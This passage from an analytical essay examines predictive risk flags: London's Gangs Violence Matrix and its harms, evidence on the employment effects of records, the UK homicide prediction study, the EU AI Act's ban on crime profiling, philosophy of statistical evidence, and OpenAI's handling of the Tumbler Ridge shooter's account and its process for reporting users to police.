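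The Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime tracked the list's make-up every October and published the figures in its *Review of the Metropolitan Police Service Gangs Violence Matrix* (2022).

| | 2013 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listed | 3,331 | 3,783 | 2,012 |
| Red | 6.5% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Amber | 40.0% | 31.2% | 29.0% |
| Green | 53.5% | 63.8% | 65.4% |
| In custody | 28.5% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
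| Under 18 | 18.8% | 13.8% | 7.7% |
| Black African-Caribbean | 78% | 78% | 80% |

Nearly two-thirds of the people on a list of violent gang members were in its lowest band, many of them with a score of zero. According to the Mayor of London's *Mayor publishes Gangs Matrix review* (2018), 38% had a zero-harm score at any given time, and people stayed on the list for more than two years on average. Amnesty International's *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018) put the share at about 40% and explained that a zero meant no charge or police intelligence had linked the person to violence in the past two years. Arditti and Bryant point out that the system included these people on purpose, to keep track of those who had joined a gang but had not been drawn into its violence. That information might be useful to detectives, but it is much less useful to a housing officer.

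Black people make up roughly 13% of London's population but made up 80% of the list. Amnesty supported its charge of racial bias by comparing two boroughs with similar levels of serious youth violence. The police had attributed far more crimes to gangs in ethnically mixed Hackney than in mostly white Bromley. Arditti and Bryant replied with figures from a different month, September 2017, when mostly white Greenwich had 196 such crimes and Hackney had 149. Neither comparison is strong evidence, and MOPAC did better by comparing the list with other police records. Black males were about 74% of the suspects and victims in cases where the police had recorded a threat to someone's life. That is close to 80%, but there were few such cases. In MOPAC's statistical model, a history of robbery, group offending and repeat offending predicted inclusion most strongly, but ethnicity had a smaller separate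 effect. Violence therefore explains much of the imbalance but apparently not all of it, and police records of violence depend partly on whom the police watch.

### From the police to the landlord

The Met had a legitimate reason for sharing the list, because the law requires it to work with councils on reducing crime, and councils could offer mentoring, training or a new home to someone trying to leave a gang.

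But the list was shared much more widely than that purpose required. Liberty's *Met to overhaul ‘racist’ Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022) lists the Home Office, local authorities, housing providers, schools, the driver licensing agency and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's job centres, as possible recipients. Liberty, a human rights organisation, says this put people at risk of eviction, exclusion from school, loss of benefits and deportation. Elizabeth Denham, then head of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, agreed that simply being on the matrix could lead to a denial of services. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s investigation into the Metropolitan Police Service’s Gangs Matrix* (2018), where she wrote this, also accepts that the database had a valid purpose. Neither Liberty nor Denham gave a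 number for evictions or refusals of service.

Denham's office served an enforcement notice on the Met in November 2018. SCL's *Met Police’s use of gang member intelligence gathering database breaches DPA 1998* (2018) quotes the notice's main findings. The Met had shared the full, unredacted list with public and private bodies, routinely sent it unencrypted, and set no limit on how long to keep people's details. In some boroughs, officers who removed a person from the matrix then kept their name on an informal list of "gang associates" on the officers' own computer drives.

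The notice also criticised the treatment of victims. At least some officers presumed that anyone who had been the victim of more than one gang-related crime was associated with a gang. The matrix did not mark such people as victims, so a council worker reading the list could easily assume that a boy who had been stabbed in two gang attacks was one of the attackers.

A council worker in Newham, east London, emailed the unredacted details of 203 people to 44 recipients, and rival gangs obtained the list. BBC News' *Newham Council fined £145,000 over gangs list leak* reports that some of those named were later victims of violence, although investigators could not say whether the leak was the cause. According to Local Government Lawyer, a redacted version had been available, and the council had no policy or agreement on how to handle the list. Sharing the list with more boroughs made such leaks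 more likely.

### Why the Met wanted to keep it

In 2021 the Met linked gangs to 81% of the shootings in which someone was hit. Arditti and Bryant complained that Amnesty had apparently consulted only eight police officers, had relied on single sources for some claims, and had used the phrase "human rights" 39 times without mentioning the right to life. They wanted a better matrix, and thought leaving a dangerous person off it was at least as bad as listing a harmless one.

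That may be true when comparing a single error of each kind. But the Met could have removed most of the people in the green band with little harm to public safety, unless the grades were meaningless, in which case the red band was no use to it either.

The Met's evidence that the matrix worked came from about 7,000 people who had been on it. Their recorded offending rose before the police added them, fell sharply while they were listed and went on falling more slowly after they came off. They also became victims less often. The Met inferred that the matrix was "key in reducing risk" and saved lives. But offending would probably have fallen anyway, because officers add people when their offending is at its worst and young men commit fewer crimes as they get older. About a third of the people on the matrix were also in custody at any one time, where they could not commit street crime. Awate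 Suleiman, a musician who later took the Met to court, says the Mayor's researchers told critics that they had allowed for age and maturity. But the Met's account mentions no comparison with similar people who were never listed, like the one RAND's evaluators made in Chicago.

### Settlement and closure

Suleiman had spent years afraid that he was on the matrix. Police had arrested him for offences he did not commit, and each case ended with dropped charges or an acquittal. He became so anxious that he sometimes could not leave his house. Liberty reports that he spent more than 30 months asking the Met whether it had listed him, and that the Met answered only after he sued, telling him it had not. His anxiety was a harm of the secrecy, but no count of false positives would include him because he was not on the matrix.

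Liberty brought the case for Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST UK, and the Met settled in November 2022, a week before the hearing. Liberty says the Met conceded that the matrix was unlawful and breached the right to private and family life. The Metropolitan Police's *Gangs Violence Matrix to be redesigned as focus on tackling violence continues* (2022), however, calls the matrix effective, does not use the word "unlawful" and credits the Mayor's office review with prompting the removal of more than 1,100 people in the green band, 65% of everyone on the list. The Met finished removing them about two weeks after the review came out, which makes it hard to believe that it had needed most of them on the list.

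The Met stopped using the matrix altogether on 13 February 2024 and replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which scores people on particular offences. Katrina Ffrench, the founder of UNJUST UK, and Whitfield acknowledge that the new tool is more systematic, that people stay on it for a limited time and that the Met does not share it with partner agencies. Ffrench is hardly a neutral judge, but these are the changes critics had asked for. About 67% of the people on the new assessment in May 2024 were Black, and Ffrench and Whitfield write that the Met could not explain why.

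### What a minor arrest costs a job applicant

Nobody seems to have counted the jobs and tenancies that people lost because of the matrix. The nearest good evidence comes from American experiments on criminal records.

Christopher Uggen and colleagues (2014), in *The Edge of Stigma*, sent pairs of young men to apply for about 300 entry-level jobs around Minneapolis and St Paul. The men in each pair were the same race and had equivalent invented work histories. One man told the employer about a disorderly conduct arrest that had not led to a conviction, and the two took turns in this role, so any consistent difference in callbacks should come from the arrest. Devah Pager had used a similar method in Milwaukee for *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003), where one man in each pair reported a drug conviction and time in prison.

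| Share of applications that led to a callback | Clean record | Marked record |
|---|---|---|
| Uggen and colleagues: white, arrest only | 38.8% | 34.7% |
| Uggen and colleagues: Black, arrest only | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| Pager: white, drug conviction | 34% | 17% |
| Pager: Black, drug conviction | 14% | 5% |

Applicants with the arrest received about one fewer callback for every 25 applications. The effect is modest, and the estimate is rough because the study covered only 300 employers. But it falls on people whom no court ever found guilty of anything, over an incident too small for most people to remember. Black applicants with a clean record still received fewer callbacks than white applicants with an arrest.

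Uggen's team then interviewed employers, many of whom said that an arrest proved nothing without a conviction. It is hard to guess whether they would be as forgiving of a police risk flag. I expect many would find it more frightening, though they might dismiss it as speculation. An employer who forgives an old scuffle does so because it is over and is probably a poor guide to the applicant's behaviour next year, whereas a flag is a police prediction about serious violence in the future.

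No published experiment appears to have tested this with applicants who differ only in a risk flag. Newer research still studies criminal records. *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* (Michael Mueller-Smith and Kevin Schnepel, 2021) used sudden changes in how courts in Harris County, Texas, treated people facing a first felony charge. Those who got a chance to avoid a conviction reoffended about half as often over the next ten years as similar people who did not, and their employment rate was about 50% higher. Both groups had faced the same kinds of charge, so most of the difference must come from what the court did afterwards.

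### Lost time and a weaker hand

A detained person can lose his job because he stops turning up for work, even if no future employer hears of the detention. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang measured this loss by comparing the defendants of lenient and strict judges, as they did to estimate violent crime by released defendants. Courts in Philadelphia and Miami assign bail judges more or less at random, so defendants who draw strict judges are on average like those who draw lenient ones, except that they are more likely to be jailed. If the strict judges' defendants do worse later, the extra detention is the likely reason.

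The researchers linked more than 400,000 cases to tax records. Among defendants whose release depended on which judge they were assigned, release raised the chance of having a formal job three to four years later by 9.4 percentage points, from about 38% among those detained. Detention also raised the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. It had no net effect on future crime because it prevented some offences while people were in jail but led to others after they came out.

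The study cannot separate the employment lost through missed shifts from the employment lost through the extra convictions, though its authors stress the convictions. The result covers only borderline defendants, which makes it more relevant to risk scores because a score is most likely to change whether those people are detained. A man jailed because of a mistaken flag may plead guilty to get home and leave with a criminal record.

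### Closed professions, self-image and avoidance

Police disclosure can shut a person out of some jobs. Employers in England who hire teachers, carers or taxi drivers can ask for an enhanced check, on which a chief constable may include information that never led to a conviction, if it seems relevant. In *R (AR) v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police* (2018), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a qualified teacher who had been driving a taxi when a passenger accused him of rape. A jury acquitted him. The police disclosed the charge and the acquittal when he applied for work, and the court held that they were entitled to. The same power covers police intelligence, so for a flagged person who wants to work with children, disclosure may be a bigger obstacle than a callback rate a few points lower.

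A flag may also change how a person behaves. The American sociologists Edwin Lemert and Howard Becker developed labelling theory in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the theory, treating someone as a deviant can push him further into deviance, because other people exclude him from ordinary company and work, he comes to see himself as they do, and he befriends others with the same label. Juan Del Toro and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this by surveying mostly Black and Latino boys over their early years of high school. Boys whom the police had stopped reported more delinquency 6, 12 and 18 months later than unstopped boys with similar earlier behaviour, and distress accounted for part of the difference. The stops were not randomly assigned, so the stopped boys may have differed in ways the survey missed.

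A secret flag can't directly change how someone sees himself if he doesn't know about it. He only notices that officers keep stopping him, as Suleiman did, and draws his own conclusions from the stops.

People who feel watched also avoid institutions that keep records. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), Sarah Brayne found that Americans who had been stopped, arrested, convicted or jailed were less likely than similar people to use hospitals, banks, schools and formal jobs. They were no less likely to volunteer or go to religious services, so general withdrawal from society does not explain the pattern. The matrix was meant partly to protect victims, but it gave young Londoners a particular reason to avoid the police, because a boy who reported a second stabbing could be given a gang label for it.

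### No acquittal from a forecast

Someone accused of a past act can produce an alibi or discredit a witness. If he is acquitted, he has a public verdict to show people, though it may not satisfy them, as the Manchester taxi driver found. A flagged person faces the unfalsifiability problem that Matsumi and Solove describe. He cannot refute the forecast by saying that he has never stabbed anyone, because the forecast is about what he might do in the future.

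A flagged man's best evidence that he is not dangerous is a record of staying out of trouble, but how much that helps depends on how common the harm is. Suppose a group of men has an average yearly risk of serious violence of 20%, but half have a 40% risk, half have no risk, and no tool can tell them apart. After one year without violence, a man's estimated risk should fall to 15%. After three years it should be about 7%, and after five about 3%, because few of the dangerous men would have gone that long without violence.

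If the harm is ten times rarer, the group's risk is 2%, with half the men at 4% and half at zero. After five peaceful years, a man's estimated risk is still about 1.8%. The men at 4% also usually get through five years without violence, so his record hardly distinguishes him from them. Good behaviour therefore lowers estimated risk most slowly for rare harms, which are the ones agencies most want to predict.

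An agency can also take credit for a listed man's good behaviour, as the Met did when listed people offended less. Even if he would never have hurt anyone, the agency can then count him as a success and a reason to keep the list.

He can still dispute an arrest on his file that belongs to somebody else. Gang membership is a claim about the present, so he can also challenge the intelligence behind it, if anyone tells him what it is. But he cannot dispute the risk score once the facts it is based on are correct.

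### What would help a flagged person

The first requirement is to tell people they have been flagged, since nobody can appeal against a list they don't know they are on. The 2022 settlement let people ask the Met whether they had been on the matrix, with limited grounds for refusal and a review by the Information Commissioner, but this helps only those who already suspect they were listed. Police can fairly object that a letter to an active gang member might expose an informant or prompt him to move a gun. That is a good reason not to notify someone graded red during an investigation, but a weak one for someone who has had a zero score for two years. Notice also carries a risk if labelling theory is right, because a fourteen-year-old may come to see himself as the police forecast describes him. A letter explaining what the file contains and how to correct it would be safer than a visit from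 officers to tell him what he is likely to become.

An appeal body could check the facts about a flagged man, ask how often people with his score turn out to be harmless, and decide whether that rate justifies what the police are doing to him, though it could not determine whether he will offend. It would help him more if the police had to make their case again at fixed intervals, without his having to ask.

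A person cannot be acquitted of a predicted crime, so the closest equivalent is for the flag to expire. If the police predict violence within a year and the year passes, the flag should end unless there is new evidence. It should also end early in a person's working life. Amanda Agan and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, found that clearing old American criminal records did not improve employment on average, except for work on gig platforms that must run background checks. They suspect that a record does lasting damage soon after it appears. Deleting a flag after ten years may therefore be too late, and it does not remove copies in a council inbox or on an officer's own drive.

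Limits on sharing the database would have prevented more of the harm in London than any appeal. A council can rehouse a frightened teenager without knowing his colour grade. But hiding a criminal record from employers can backfire, as Agan and Sonja Starr showed in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws there barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. The applicants' names suggested they were Black or white. Among employers who had asked about records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the question was removed, and 43% more afterwards. Employers who could no longer ask seem to have guessed from race, and to have overestimated how many Black applicants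 had a conviction.

This is a serious warning about withholding records that employers already rely on. It is a weaker argument for disclosing risk flags, because most employers have never seen them and don't miss them. It is safest to withhold flags before employers get used to having them. Where employers already know that such lists exist and which groups are mostly on them, secrecy alone will not stop them from guessing who is flagged, so the law against racial discrimination must also be enforced.

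Compensation rarely reaches the people who were harmed. Newham's £145,000 fine went to public funds, not to the 203 people on the leaked list. British law lets people claim for distress caused by misuse of their data, but they have to know what happened and prove it. The Met planned to destroy the matrix data on 13 February 2025. When the minister Sackman (2025), in *Gangs*, was asked in Parliament how this would affect access to justice, she replied that the Met had already extended retention for 12 months and was independent of the government in such matters. Deleting the data removes the flag but also destroys the evidence for a claim, so the Met should have told everyone on the matrix before setting a date.

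## Britain's murder prediction research and the European Union's ban

In April 2025 Statewatch, a British civil liberties charity, revealed that the UK's Ministry of Justice was running a "Homicide Prediction Project" to find out how well it could predict serious violence by people on probation. Two months earlier, the European Union had begun to ban some ways of predicting a person's crimes, having decided that they were unacceptable even if they worked.

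### Fifty-eight kinds of homicide

In 2021 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, asked whether sharing more data between police and probation staff would improve predictions of serious violence. His question led to the project, according to the ministry's final report, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025). Statewatch dates the start of the work to January 2023. The ministry later renamed the project "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment", according to Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data*.

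The Ministry of Justice was predicting a much broader category of crime than killing, although Desmarais (2025) told Euronews readers that the programme would "decide how likely someone is to kill". The ministry's *Target variable definition* lists 58 offences that counted as "homicide", including wounding, arson endangering life and setting spring guns to injure trespassers. Officials wanted to include near misses because a few millimetres can determine whether a stabbing is fatal. Setchi and colleagues estimate that courts in England and Wales convict people of such offences more than 4,600 times a year, compared with about 600 homicides. Their report more accurately calls the target "serious violence".

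### Whose records the ministry used

The researchers combined probation files, risk questionnaires completed by probation staff, prison records, criminal histories from the Police National Computer, and local records from the Greater Manchester and West Midlands police forces. This gave them more than 1,500 variables on 274,811 people, all of whom had at least one conviction and a full risk assessment before 2015. They then checked which of these people were convicted of serious violence over the next nine years.

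Statewatch and the ministry disagree about whether the project also used data on people without convictions. Statewatch obtained a copy of an agreement for Greater Manchester Police to share data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. Computing reported that officials denied using data on anyone without a conviction. The Ministry of Justice (2023) had already said, in reply to a freedom of information request, that it took police data only on the convicted group.

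Both accounts could be partly right, because someone with a conviction may also appear in police files as a victim or witness. The final report supports the ministry's account of whom the researchers studied. Local police data covered at most 8.7% of the group, or about 24,000 people, far fewer than the agreement allowed for. But the police may have sent more data than the researchers analysed.

The dispute matters because many people think, as Alec Walen does, that a conviction for a serious crime changes what the state may do to someone. Yet the ministry was also predicting violent crime by people with no recorded violent offence, who made up 36% of the group, or about 99,000 people.

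The ministry said in 2023 that the work was purely research and would not affect anyone's path through the justice system, although its internal documents mentioned "future operationalisation". When Griff Ferris, a researcher for Statewatch, asked again the next year, the Ministry of Justice (2024) replied that too little had changed to justify a new answer and that it had not reviewed the project internally.

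It published the final report on 16 December 2025 and does not appear to have put the model into use since. But Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison behaviour to the risk tools that probation staff already use, and encourage police forces to develop their own predictors for people with convictions. They add that this work could support research into similar models for people without convictions, so Statewatch had good reason to ask what the research might lead to.

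### What the model found

Courts convicted 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women of serious violence during the nine years. Setchi and colleagues report that their best model's flags were correct about 20% of the time for men and 7% for women. On new data, the figures were 18% for men and 4.5% for women, though that test included few women. The new-data figures imply likelihood ratios of about 4.7 for men and 2.4 for women, within the range that Pollanen gives for violence scores in American courts.

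The model classified 93.5% of men in the unseen data correctly, but flagging nobody would have been correct for about 95.5% of them. The published figures for men in the training data imply that it flagged about 4% of them, including roughly one in six of those whom courts later convicted of violence.

Newer techniques hardly improved the predictions. On the researchers' main measure, guessing would score 0.045 for men and a perfect model would score 1. Their preferred machine-learning method scored 0.139. Logistic regression, the older method behind the ministry's current tool, scored 0.137.

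Some of the most sensitive data added little. The ministry had expected "health markers", which included mental health, addiction and self-harm, to have significant predictive power, but no health variable was among the hundred best predictors for men. Local police records, which included dropped charges, did not improve the model's predictions, though the sample was small. Behaviour in prison was more informative. About 17% of men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff later committed serious violence, which was four times the group average and nearly as high as the rate among men flagged by a model with 40 variables.

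Many of the probation officers interviewed wanted police data for a different reason, saying that prompt news of arrests, domestic callouts and weapons incidents would help them manage cases. An officer who hears that a man was arrested with a knife last week knows to ask him about it. A risk score covering nine years is much less help to her, since an 18% risk over that period is only about 2% a year if spread evenly.

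The study may also have left out some of the people most relevant to its question. The researchers excluded anyone who had spent at least 90% of the nine years in custody, because such people had little chance to offend. That rule would seem to exclude a man who killed someone in the first ten months and has been in prison ever since.

Statewatch warned that the project would build racial bias into its predictions. Setchi and colleagues found similar false positive rates across five ethnic groups after controlling for differences in reoffending and in characteristics such as age. This is only partly reassuring, because controlling for such differences can hide a gap in how often harmless people from each group are flagged, like the one in Broward County.

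### Five hundred killers among fifty million people

Predicting homicide alone would have been far harder. The Office for National Statistics counted 522 homicide victims in England and Wales in the year to March 2025, or 8.6 per million people (*Homicide in England and Wales*, 2026). Police had charged 527 suspects by December 2025. Courts will acquit some and police will charge others later, so we will assume that 500 people killed someone that year, out of about 50 million aged 16 or over. We will also assume that a test flags 90% of future killers and 10% of everyone else, as in the report's first worked example.

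The table applies the same test to people known to the probation service, assuming that there are 275,000 of them, as in the ministry's study, and that 60 commit murder in a year. The serious offences reported to the service in 2022/23 had led to 60 murder convictions by September 2024.

| | Everyone aged 16 or over | People known to probation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 50,000,000 | 275,000 |
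| Killers in a year | 500 | 60 |
| Killers flagged | 450 | 54 |
| Other people flagged | about 5,000,000 | about 27,500 |
| Flags that are right | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 510 |

No government could watch, let alone detain, five million people to find 450 killers. Testing only people on probation would make each flag about twenty times as likely to be right, but more than 500 people would still be under suspicion for each murderer found. The ministry's own model was about half as strong as this hypothetical test, judging by its likelihood ratio for men.

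The ministry defined "homicide" broadly and followed people for nine years, which raised the base rate from about 0.02% for murder in one year to 4.2%. A higher base rate makes a flag more likely to be right, but a correct flag may refer to a wounding eight years later, which would justify far less interference now than an imminent murder.

### What Article 5(1)(d) bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans the sale or use of AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban applies regardless of how often the predictions are right. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their behaviour. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment is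 already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

The Act's preamble states that people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour". It mentions nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car as characteristics that cannot support a prediction by themselves.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), for example, police may not use AI to predict terrorism solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. They also may not give a child a higher risk score simply because a brother or friend has one. A tax authority may not choose people for criminal investigation solely because of a profile that includes dual nationality and number of children.

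The ban still allows police to use software that spots suspicious behaviour in a crowd, if an officer properly assesses what it finds. They may also forecast where crimes will happen, as long as they do not turn an area's risk into a score for a particular person. The word "solely" could make the ban easy to evade, so the Commission insists that any additional facts must be real and meaningful. It would not be enough for an officer to approve whatever the computer recommends.

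The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* treats the provision as a limited ban that leaves many kinds of crime forecasting lawful. The ministry's model would probably be lawful too if Britain were still in the EU, because it relies heavily on past convictions, which are verifiable, and probation staff use such scores alongside their own judgement. The Act separately lists police tools that predict reoffending or assess past criminal behaviour as high-risk systems that must meet extra requirements, so lawmakers evidently expected some of them to remain in use.

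The Act might not cover a points table like the one behind London's gang database, because a system that only carries out rules written by people does not count as AI under the Act.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It requires a case-by-case assessment, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No authority appears to have announced a penalty under Article 5(1)(d). In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, but did not propose rewording this ban.

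### Six taxis in ten

The EU's distinction between profiles and facts about a crime resembles an older one in philosophy, between statistical and individualised evidence. Judith Jarvis Thomson discusses it in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), using the case of a woman who crashes her car at night while swerving to avoid a taxi. Of the ten taxis in town that night, six belong to Red Cab and four to Green Cab. Red Cab is therefore 60% likely to be responsible, which seems to be enough for a civil court, where the claimant only has to show that her case is more likely than not. Yet most people think the court should not make Red Cab pay.

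Thomson argues that the evidence has no suitable causal connection with the accident, because Red Cab would have had six taxis on the road whichever company's driver caused it. But if a witness says that the taxi looked red, the accident helped to cause her testimony. Thomson thinks that without such a connection, a court would reach the right verdict only by luck.

Her account is more flexible than Sorensen's rule that a crime must help cause the verdict. She also accepts evidence of something that caused the crime or shares a cause with it, so a forecast can rest on individualised evidence if, for example, the man has bought a gun and described his plan.

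Risk scores are harder to classify. A prisoner's assault on an officer and his later assault on a stranger may both come from the same violent temper, so the prison record would pass Thomson's test. His age, 22, has a much weaker connection to the later assault, though youth may contribute to violence too. The ministry's model combined both kinds of fact into a single number.

### Would the evidence have been different?

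David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offer a different explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call a belief sensitive when the person probably would not have held it if it were false. A court that blamed Red Cab because of its six taxis would have done so even if a Green Cab driver had caused the crash, whereas a court that relied on a good eyewitness probably would not have.

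Sensitivity is often thought to be part of what turns a true belief into knowledge, but Enoch and colleagues doubt that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They would prefer a court that made fewer mistakes to one whose verdicts more often counted as knowledge. They think sensitivity matters because it gives people a reason to obey the law. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 spectators at a stadium got in without paying. If a court would convict any of the thousand on that figure alone, buying a ticket doesn't protect a spectator from conviction, so spectators have less reason to buy one.

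This is close to Greene's objection to prepunishment, and it shows what is wrong with some predictors in the ministry's model. Age at first sanction was among the strongest predictors. A man of 30 who got his first caution at 13 cannot change that, so this part of his score would stay the same even if he gave up violence.

A single secret conviction based on statistics would seem unjust even though it would hardly weaken anyone's reasons to obey the law. Thomson's account explains this reaction better than the incentive argument does, because the verdict would be a matter of luck no matter how few people knew about it.

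### Predictors that people can avoid

Renée Jorgensen, who previously published as Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, applies the problem to risk prediction in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (2022). Critics often complain that predictive tools violate a right to be "treated as an individual". Jorgensen thinks this right protects people's claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. The right allows the use of statistics, but requires that people can foresee which facts will count against them and deliberately avoid them.

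A previous conviction for assault usually passes this test, because people know that assault is a crime and that convictions have consequences. Sex, age and place of birth fail it. Any predictor hidden in a secret formula, like the one used to score Eric Loomis, also fails, because people can't avoid something if they don't know it affects their score.

The test explains why a flag can be unfair even if it is accurate. Suppose men from one estate commit twice as many robberies as men from another. Using the address would improve the forecast, but a law-abiding man on the first estate would face extra suspicion because of what his neighbours did. He could escape it only by moving, which he may be unable to afford. Debt is also avoidable for some people and not for others. A court applying Jorgensen's test would have to decide how hard a predictor can be to avoid before it no longer counts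 as avoidable.

### All evidence generalises

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), Frederick Schauer doubts that statistical and individualised evidence differ deeply. No court could convict anyone if generalising about people were always unjust. Juries rely on generalisations about witnesses, and DNA evidence depends openly on statistics about how rarely two people share a profile, yet few people object to either.

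Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *We Are All Different* (2011) that treating someone as an individual cannot mean ignoring statistics and may require using all the relevant information that is reasonably available. A man's criminal record, work history and conduct in prison distinguish him from other men of his age, so a score that includes them treats him more individually than one based on age alone. On this account, using 1,500 variables was a way for the ministry to respect people as individuals. The account must include a separate right to privacy to explain why the state should sometimes know less.

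Schauer is right that individualised evidence also relies on generalisations, but that doesn't make it equivalent to statistical evidence. A DNA match is strong evidence partly because the blood at the scene gets its profile from the person who left it. If someone else had left it, the test would almost certainly have excluded the accused. The six taxis, or a man's age, would be the same whoever was responsible. Thomson, and Enoch and colleagues, can therefore accept that all evidence relies on generalisations and still distinguish evidence that depends on what a particular person did.

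Their accounts mainly concern what courts need before holding someone liable, so they are harder to use against every action based on a forecast. A probation officer who arranges an extra appointment is not declaring anyone guilty. If a state needed individualised evidence of a coming crime before it could offer help, many people would get no help until they were already planning to hurt someone.

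### Where the law and the argument differ

Article 5(1)(d) follows the moral distinction in one important respect, by requiring verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity, a link similar to Thomson's causal connection. Jorgensen would also reject most of the characteristics mentioned in the preamble, such as nationality and place of birth.

The ban allows some predictions to which Jorgensen's objection would still apply. Once a prediction includes a meaningful fact about a person's conduct, the ban no longer prevents developers from adding that person's age or address to the same score. Those details can then determine which of two men with identical records receives closer supervision.

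The ban also depends too heavily on profiling, as Carlo Gatti argues in his essay for the University of Turku. Police can respond that they predict where crime will happen rather than who will commit it. But a harmless man on a flagged street may be stopped repeatedly because of other people's offences, which is much the same burden that makes profiling objectionable.

The law also does not distinguish between responses to a prediction. A council probably could not use an AI profile of likely offenders to choose which teenagers to offer sports coaching, even though the teenagers could turn it down. The police could still use a crime map to send patrols to those teenagers' streets every night.

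## Chatbot companies that report users to the police

Chatbot companies can read what users say they intend to do, which is usually better evidence about them than their age or their friends' arrests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, search conversations for signs of planned violence and report some users to the police, though in the best-known case, OpenAI did not report the user.

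### The account OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026 a shooting at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, five of them students. OpenAI had banned the 18-year-old attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April 2026. According to techyes' *Tumbler ridge chagpt openai lawsuit* (2026), he said, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

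Victims' families and survivors are suing OpenAI. According to Claims Journal (2026), they say an automated system flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning". They say an internal safety team read the chats and recommended giving them to the police, but company leaders overruled the team and closed the account. The attacker then opened another. OpenAI said she must have evaded its safeguards, while the families say there were no safeguards to stop her and that she followed OpenAI's own instructions for returning after a ban.

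Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that the plaintiffs blame OpenAI's global affairs team and its head, the political strategist Chris Lehane, for blocking the report. Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, told reporters it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon's denial concerns who made the decision, but Altman's apology makes clear that OpenAI banned the account and did not call the police.

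On 21 September 2026 the province of British Columbia and the local school board also sued OpenAI. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), a consultant's reading of the court papers, counts theirs as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in the federal court for northern California. The province wants to recover public money, including the cost of policing, health care and a replacement school. It accuses OpenAI of failing to warn the police, of supplying ChatGPT again to someone it had banned for violent misuse, and of carelessly carrying out its public promise to detect and report threats. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has not yet answered them on the merits and says that the cases belong in British Columbia. In April it told reporters that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence and had already strengthened its safeguards, according to NPR's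 *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026).

The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But the RCMP, Canada's national police force, would have received that call about eight months before the shooting. Officers would have needed to find something they could act on, and the effect of their action would have had to last until then. The province has not read the chats, and its attorney general has complained that the company would not hand them over (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). They may show a detailed plan that any officer would have taken seriously, or something much vaguer.

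Whether OpenAI made a bad decision in June 2025 also depends on how many other users had equally alarming chats but never attacked anyone. Suppose it closed 1,000 accounts that year over such chats, and one of those users went on to kill. Reporting all of them would have sent the police to 999 people who were not going to attack anyone. Many people would accept that if officers only knocked on the door and asked about guns. But if the plaintiffs are right that reviewers picked out this account to report to the police, the group of comparable users was much smaller and the decision looks worse. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how many users it banned for violence without reporting them.

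### From a flag to a referral

The day before the first families sued, the company explained its procedure in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It has four stages:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories, reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files.
2. Trained staff read the flagged conversation along with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on.
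3. For a small share of cases, investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Experts in mental health and behaviour advise on difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

The final standard is looser than it sounds. OpenAI calls its criteria flexible because a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means or timing of an attack. That flexibility is sensible, since few people type out a complete plan. But if the user has not said when he will act, staff have to guess whether the danger is imminent, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether they had applied the standard.

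OpenAI bans most of the users it penalises for violent content and takes no further action. A ban does little harm to a harmless person, but it doesn't warn anyone about a dangerous one, and the company can no longer see his chats unless it recognises his next account. OpenAI also has some options between banning a user and reporting him to the police. ChatGPT can direct users to crisis services, and the company may alert parents whose account is linked to a teenager's if it sees signs of acute distress. In April it was also preparing to let adults name a trusted contact.

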